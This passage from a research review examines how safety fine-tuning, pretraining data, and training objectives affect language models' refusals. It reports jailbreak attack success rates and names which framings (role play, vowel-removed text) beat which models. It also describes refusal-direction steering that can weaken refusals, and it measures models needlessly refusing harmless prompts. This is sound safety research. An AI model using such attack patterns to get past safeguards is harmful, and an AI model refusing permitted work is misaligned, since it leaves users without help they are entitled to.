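| Model | Fixed refusals | Answers from an instruct model | NEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% to 74.8% | 46.5% to 63.8% | 28.8% to 58.7% |
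| Mistral 7B | 23.9% to 86.5% | 18.3% to 73.2% | 10.5% to 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% to 79.8% | 37.7% to 68.7% | 35.1% to 60.6% |

NEST was safest at both points on all three models, so training a model to give more varied safe responses did not make it more likely to help with harmful requests. The claim that NEST makes safety last longer has weaker support. On Qwen, harmful answers rose by 30 points with NEST and 26 with fixed refusals, so NEST ended with fewer harmful answers only because it started with fewer. On Llama, NEST did slow the loss of safety, as harmful answers rose by 26 points compared with 38 with fixed refusals. NEST also slowed the loss when the additional training used GSM8K's mathematics problems. Refusals fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with NEST and from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals.

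Zhang and colleagues also built preference pairs for DPO by sampling 50 answers to each prompt and favouring those that were both safe and helpful. They compared these NEST pairs with the dataset's original pairs on three models. After later training, the rate of harmful answers was two to four percentage points lower with the NEST pairs, but still between 46% and 84%. The more natural responses helped, but the later training removed most of the protection.

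NEST's responses differ from stock refusals in length and content as well as variety. The experiments therefore support combining all three, but they can't show that variety alone made the difference.

### Changing only the wording

*Refuse without Refusal* comes closer to isolating the effect of variety. It applied SFT to the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. In the standard version, each safety example began with a refusal statement, followed by an explanation. Another version kept the explanations but replaced the refusal statements with 15 different phrasings. The table shows how often the models complied with harmless prompts that look dangerous (from XSTest and OKTest, a similar benchmark) and with harmful prompts (from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct).

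| Safety examples | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal and explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| 15 phrasings and explanation | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and explanation | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |

Varying the statement made the model answer many more harmless prompts without increasing its compliance with harmful ones. A model trained with the polite opening still declined far more harmless prompts than one trained on explanations alone, even though the opening contains no refusal. This suggests that repetition itself teaches a model to react to surface features of a prompt.

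Another experiment in the same study supports this. The researchers added the refusal statement only to training examples whose prompts contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", compliance with harmless prompts containing it fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with harmless "kill" and "steal" prompts hardly changed.

These experiments vary the wording by hand and train with ordinary SFT, so they don't test a diversity objective. They do show that a model can vary how it words refusals while staying consistent about which requests it refuses. Diverse refusals don't eliminate over-refusal, however. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) train a model under attack to match its own response to the original, undisguised request. Its refusals are far more varied than those from training on a template, and it resists attacks better, but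 it still refuses too many harmless requests.

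## Why the same objective gives different results on different models

In the ReDiPO experiments, one DPO recipe raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama 3.1 8B by 14 percentage points but hardly changed that of Qwen3 4B or Olmo 3 7B. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that after a small amount of training on harmless data, the ASR depended mostly on the model and little on the objective. Model size alone doesn't explain such differences. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), larger fine-tuned models were not always safer than models with 1 or 2 billion parameters on the same prompts.

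Researchers have looked for the cause in a model's pretraining, how strongly it already refuses, how it computes a refusal, and the mix of training data. Some differences between models may also be noise.

### Identical training after different pretraining

The best-controlled evidence concerns pretraining. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the researchers started with a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, taken after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained six copies of it, each on another 500 million tokens of a single kind: web text, differently filtered web text, discussions of values and AI behavior, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, which included refusals, and the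 same DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs from UltraFeedback.

A model can refuse more than another after DPO because it started higher or because it lost less. To separate these, the researchers measured refusal erosion:

$$E_b=R_b(\theta^{\text{SFT}})-R_b(\theta^{\text{post}}),\qquad R_b(\theta)=\frac{\text{prompts in benchmark } b \text{ that model } \theta \text{ refuses}}{\text{all prompts in } b}$$

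Here θ^SFT is the model after SFT, and θ^post is the same model after the next stage. For example, averaged over three benchmarks, the web-text branch refused 89.5% of harmful prompts after SFT and 57.3% after DPO, an erosion of 32.2 points. The safety-text branch started slightly lower, at 88.2%, but lost only 24.0 points.

| Benchmark | Web-text branch lost | Safety-text branch lost | Difference |
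|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

Before DPO, the two branches scored within about a point of each other on refusals, capability and instruction-following, so a developer testing them at that stage would have seen no reason to prefer either. DPO also changed the weights of both branches by almost the same amount, which rules out the explanation that the safety-text branch barely learned from it.

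The safety-text branch kept a general tendency to refuse. Its refusal rate fell about 11 points less than the web-text branch's on OR-Bench's toxic prompts, but also about 13 points less on the harmless prompts in the benchmark's hard subset. The researchers found at most a weak difference between the branches when they used a classifier to judge whether the answers were harmful, so the result is strong evidence about refusals but weak evidence about harm.

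### What the last text contains, and when it comes

The protection depended on the kind of text. Mathematics and the differently filtered web text gave none. The text about values and AI behavior contained more refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the safety-text branch probably wasn't just copying phrases.

The effect of synthetic educational text is harder to explain. It protected refusals on XSTest and BeaverTails but little on AdvBench, and after DPO, the model branch trained on it had an overall refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the branch trained on safety text. Something other than safety content can therefore produce at least part of the protection.

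The researchers also trained two branches on both the safety text and the filtered web text, in opposite orders. These are the refusals each lost during DPO, in percentage points:

| Order | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

Both branches were trained on the same text, but the branch that ended with the safety text lost 15 fewer points on average. So training on safety text at some point in late pretraining isn't enough.

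In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They added refusals and rewritten harmful text from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. Models in the last group saw only safe text, and before any post-training they were the least safe. Every model then received the same instruction tuning, followed by SFT on GSM8K's mathematics problems. With ordinary sampling, the model that first saw the safety material after 20% of pretraining best kept its safety through the GSM8K training.

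An earlier start also means more safety material, but Sam and colleagues found that more material didn't consistently make a model safer. Timing therefore seems to matter separately from quantity. Their margins of error appear to reflect variation from repeatedly sampling each model, not from repeating pretraining, so some of the differences between start times could be due to chance.

### Other objectives and longer pretraining

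The difference between the web-text and safety-text branches also appeared with other kinds of training. The GRPO runs in the table rewarded correct answers to one kind of arithmetic problem and included a KL penalty. The researchers branched Pythia-1B, another open model, at about 50 billion tokens. The margins of error come from the spread across three runs.

| Training after SFT | Web-text branch lost | Safety-text branch lost | Difference |
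|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, GRPO on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| OLMo, GRPO on reaching a target number | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 ± 8.4 |
| Pythia, DPO on UltraFeedback | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 ± 3.7 |

In each GRPO experiment, both branches learned the task equally well. On greatest common divisors, for example, their accuracy rose from near zero to about 59%. The result for the second task varies too much to be convincing by itself. The two Pythia branches started from different refusal rates (84.3% for web text and 79.6% for safety text), so that comparison is less controlled than the one on OLMo. Still, the safety-text branch started lower than the web-text branch and ended 10 points higher, and this time it refused no more harmless prompts.

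Cho, Song and colleagues claim that checkable rewards preserve safety, but in the GRPO runs, the web-text branch's refusals fell 17 points as it learned to calculate greatest common divisors. That task has nothing to do with harmful requests, and a program can check every answer perfectly. These small models had to learn the task almost from nothing, which may explain why their refusals fell more than those of the larger models that Cho, Song and colleagues studied.

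The effect fades as the final window becomes a smaller share of pretraining. On the full set of prompts, including those that overlap with the safety text, the difference in erosion was 9.1 points when the 500-million-token window followed 49 billion other tokens. The difference was 3.0 points, within the margin of error, after 504 billion tokens and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Shrinking the window at the original starting point also weakened the effect, which was still clear with 50 million tokens but nearly vanished with 5 million.

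Deployed models have usually been trained on trillions of tokens. One percent of a 4-trillion-token run would be 40 billion tokens, 80 times the longest window in the experiment, so nobody knows whether a proportionally larger window would work at that scale. Longer pretraining also increased refusals by itself. After the same SFT and DPO, the web-text branch of the 4-trillion-token checkpoint refused about 85% of harmful prompts, compared with 57% for the early checkpoint's web-text branch.

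### Chance differences between pretraining runs

Models pretrained on the same data can still differ. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with three 1-billion-parameter base models for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three models for each dataset differed only in their random seed. They gave each base model the same SFT and DPO twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

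The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in how often models failed to refuse, the individual pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are imprecise, with the interval for the dataset's share running from 12% to 70%.

Chance mattered even more for which prompts a model failed on. Chang and colleagues measured how closely models' failure rates on each prompt were correlated. The correlation was 0.98 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.81 for models from different runs on the same data, and only slightly lower, at 0.78, for models pretrained on different data.

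If one Llama model and one Gemma model respond differently to the same training, the cause could be their design, their data, or random variation between pretraining runs. This complicates any comparison between finished models, including the refusal–compliance audit.

### How firmly a model already refuses

How strongly a model already refuses should affect the result of training. It affects the optimum in reward-based training. When preference pairs are built from the model's own responses, it also affects how many pairs consist of two refusals, and training on such pairs made models refuse less in experiments by Razin and colleagues.

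A model's refusal rate, however, is a poor guide to how it will respond to an objective. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models that can answer in Arabic and tested them on AraSafe, a set of 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. After SFT, they applied DPO with 10,000 pairs that favoured a refusal over a harmful answer and 10,000 that favoured a helpful answer over a needless refusal. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful prompts refused.

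| Model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% |
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% |

The pairs should have taught every model to refuse more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones, but none improved on both. Llama became more inclined to refuse in general and the Qwen models less, even though Llama and the smaller Qwen model started at almost the same point. Each model moved much the same way when the researchers rearranged the training file, so the shifts are unlikely to be accidents of one run. There is no direct result for the fifth model, Fanar, with these pairs, but it moved the same way as Llama when trained on pairs that never penalised a needless refusal.

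When models always choose the most likely next token, as they did in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, they can also have the same refusal rate but differ in how strongly they refuse. If training lowers the log-odds of refusing by 1, a model with a 55% chance of refusing drops to 31% and complies, while a model with a 99% chance drops to 97% and still refuses. The safety text may have strengthened refusals in a way the refusal rate doesn't show, but the paper doesn't report the probabilities needed to check.

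### Three objectives on three models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with SFT, reasoning-augmented SFT and ORPO. Reasoning-augmented SFT uses examples that include written reasoning about whether a request is safe before the answer.

They tested the models on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, 60 StrongREJECT requests, each in one plain and six disguised forms, and XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether responses were harmful and a list of phrases to identify refusals.

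| Model and training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
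| Qwen, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

How the models differed depended on the objective. With ORPO, all three models refused about a third of harmless prompts, but the ASR on WildJailbreak ranged from 3.4% to 21.8%. With reasoning-augmented SFT, the ASR varied much less, but refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 0.8% to 42.8%. A model's safety before post-training did not determine its safety afterward, since Gemma's base model was the least safe of the three on both sets of attacks and its ORPO version was the safest.

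Some weaknesses came from the model regardless of the objective. After SFT, Llama and Gemma were most vulnerable to role play and similar framings. Qwen resisted those better but was weaker against scrambled text, such as requests with the vowels removed. Vowel removal accounts for about 11 of the 16 successful StrongREJECT attacks on Qwen's ORPO version.

ORPO had the lowest ASR in every comparison, although its lead over reasoning-augmented SFT on Qwen's StrongREJECT results is too small to count. But the ORPO versions were trained on different data. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set of 11,179 prompts by matching the BeaverTails portion with the original dataset. This set apparently contained no ordinary instructions. ORPO's advantage could therefore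 come from a much higher share of safety data, even though the paper presents the objective as the only difference.

For the same reason, the result doesn't overturn the earlier studies that ranked ORPO last among preference methods. Those studies compared it with DPO and KTO, which this study left out.

### Refusal directions and activation patching

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how each model computes a refusal. As a model reads a prompt, every layer represents the text as a vector, called an activation. They recorded the activations for N = 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, and took the difference between the two averages at each layer l:

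$$\mathbf{r}^{(l)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{harmful}}\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{harmless}}\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)}$$

This difference is the refusal direction. Adding a multiple of it to a model's activations, which researchers call steering, usually makes the model refuse more, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less.

Activation patching finds the parts of a model that affect whether it refuses. The researchers run the model on a harmful prompt, replace one part's activation with the one recorded on a harmless prompt, and measure how much this changes the model's preference for a refusal word over a compliant one. Suppose the preference scores 4 on the harmful prompt, −2 on the harmless prompt and 1 after the replacement. The effect is (1 − 4)/(−2 − 4) = 0.5, so this part accounts for half of the difference. A negative effect means that the part's original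 activation lowered the preference for refusal.

These parts are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. The table summarises the main patterns.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar refusal directions | SFT and ORPO | SFT and ORPO | SFT and ORPO |
| Main parts after SFT | One attention head | Spread evenly | MLPs |
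| Main parts after reasoning SFT | MLPs | MLPs, unevenly | MLPs |
| Main parts after ORPO | Spread over MLPs | Spread evenly | MLPs |
| General knowledge under steering | Collapses | Stable | Depends on the layer |

The result in the first row depends on the training objective. In all three models, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after reasoning-augmented SFT. The format of the answers may contribute, since a model that has learned to reason first doesn't start a refusal right after reading the prompt. But Llama often skipped the reasoning on plainly harmful requests and still showed the same pattern, so format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

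The effect of steering depends more on the model. Steering Llama's SFT version towards refusal reduced its accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero. Gemma's SFT version kept an accuracy of about 53% under steering twice as strong. For Qwen's SFT version, the same strength halved accuracy at some layers and had no effect at others. An intervention that makes one model safer could therefore severely reduce another's accuracy.

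Which parts of a model are most influential depends on both the model and the training objective. Qwen relied on MLPs under every objective, whereas the most influential parts of Llama and Gemma changed with the objective.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the SFT versions of Llama and Gemma are vulnerable because their refusals depend on a few attention heads. This fits Llama, where one head worked against refusal most strongly after SFT and least after ORPO. It doesn't fit Gemma, whose SFT version spread refusal evenly across heads and was still about as vulnerable as Llama's. Gemma's ORPO version also spread refusal evenly, and no StrongREJECT attack succeeded against it.

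There are other reasons to think that internal representation matters. For example, the CHES score for likelihood displacement depends on a model's hidden embeddings, so the same preference pair could harm one model but not another. But the refusal direction didn't explain the clearest case of diverging models, the web-text and safety-text branches in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, because it didn't separate them cleanly.

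### A data mixture that suits one model

Models also differ in how much refusal data they need. Zbib and colleagues ran SFT on mixtures of helpful answers and refusals, and found that the best mixture for one model could be poor for another. Each cell again gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful ones.

| Model | Before SFT | 5% refusals | 20% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
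| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 17.7% / 92.4% | 25.8% / 94.7% |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8% / 74.7% | 8.6% / 79.0% | 13.3% / 86.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 26.1% / 93.5% | 34.9% / 96.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.0% | 32.4% / 95.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.8% / 92.0% | 27.8% / 95.8% |

When trained on a mixture with 5% refusals, ALLaM refused more harmful prompts and slightly fewer harmless ones. The same mixture greatly reduced Fanar's needless refusals but left it answering a fifth of the harmful prompts. Fanar did better with 20% refusals, but Llama refused more than a third of harmless prompts at that share. When the researchers trained on refusals alone, ALLaM, Fanar and Llama refused over 95% of harmless prompts within ten steps, or 320 examples. The two Qwen models took up to 30 steps to pass 80%.

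Zbib and colleagues warn against treating these results as causal effects of the ratio, because they didn't keep the amount of training equal across mixtures. The difference between ALLaM and Fanar is still fairly reliable. Across five runs with 5% refusals, ALLaM refused between 91.6% and 92.7% of harmful prompts, and Fanar refused between 79.0% and 84.4%. It is less certain how many of the other answers were harmful.

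*DataRx* (2026) found the same dependence in English. It mixed safety examples into training for ordinary tasks, and some safety datasets helped considerably with certain combinations of model and task but did little or made things worse with others.

One possible reason is that the same data is more familiar to some models than to others. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested this by training Llama 3.2 1B on about 14,600 harmless questions with human-written answers, and separately on the same questions with its own answers. Training on its own answers reduced the model's safety far less. The training procedure was the same, so the loss came mainly from content or style in the human-written answers that was new to the model. If the same holds for other models, a dataset should reduce safety least in the model whose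 answers it most resembles.

### Noise between runs

Some apparent differences between models would disappear if researchers repeated the training. Fraser and colleagues trained each of their models five times with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B fulfilled between 73% and 82% of SORRY-Bench requests depending on the seed, with the same data and settings.

Test settings can also affect models unequally. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models in that study more harmful on average but had no visible effect on the Mistral models. A researcher who compared the two families at only one temperature could mistake part of the temperature effect for an effect of training.

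Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained each combination of model and objective once. When they ran the same Gemma checkpoint twice on 256 harmless prompts, with the same hardware and software, 18 refusals became compliant answers. Noise of this size could easily explain the three-point gap in WildJailbreak ASR between the ORPO versions of Llama and Qwen, but it can't plausibly explain the 42-point gap in needless refusals between Llama and Gemma after reasoning-augmented SFT.

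Even large gaps in refusal rates can be unreliable. In an earlier round of DPO, Zbib and colleagues trained versions of Llama on the same preference pairs, arranged differently in the file. One version refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and another 74.8%. The arrangement may not have been the cause, because the training software reshuffled the examples.

### Which causes researchers have tested

Experiments have established that pretraining is one cause of these differences. Changing only the last text a model was pretrained on, or only the order of that text, changed how much refusal DPO removed. Changing only the random seed of pretraining changed which jailbreaks worked. These experiments used models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Repeated runs have also confirmed that randomness in post-training and sampling can produce sizeable differences.

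The evidence on training data is less complete. Fraser and colleagues isolated the effect of unfamiliar answers, but only in one small model. The Arabic study varied the share of refusals without keeping the amount of training constant.

The strength of a model's existing refusals and how it represents them internally are still only proposed causes of the different results. Steering experiments show that refusal directions can control a trained model's refusals, but not that these directions determine how the model responds to further training. To test that, researchers would have to change the strength of a model's refusals or its refusal direction, train the original and altered versions with the same objective, and compare how much their refusals erode.
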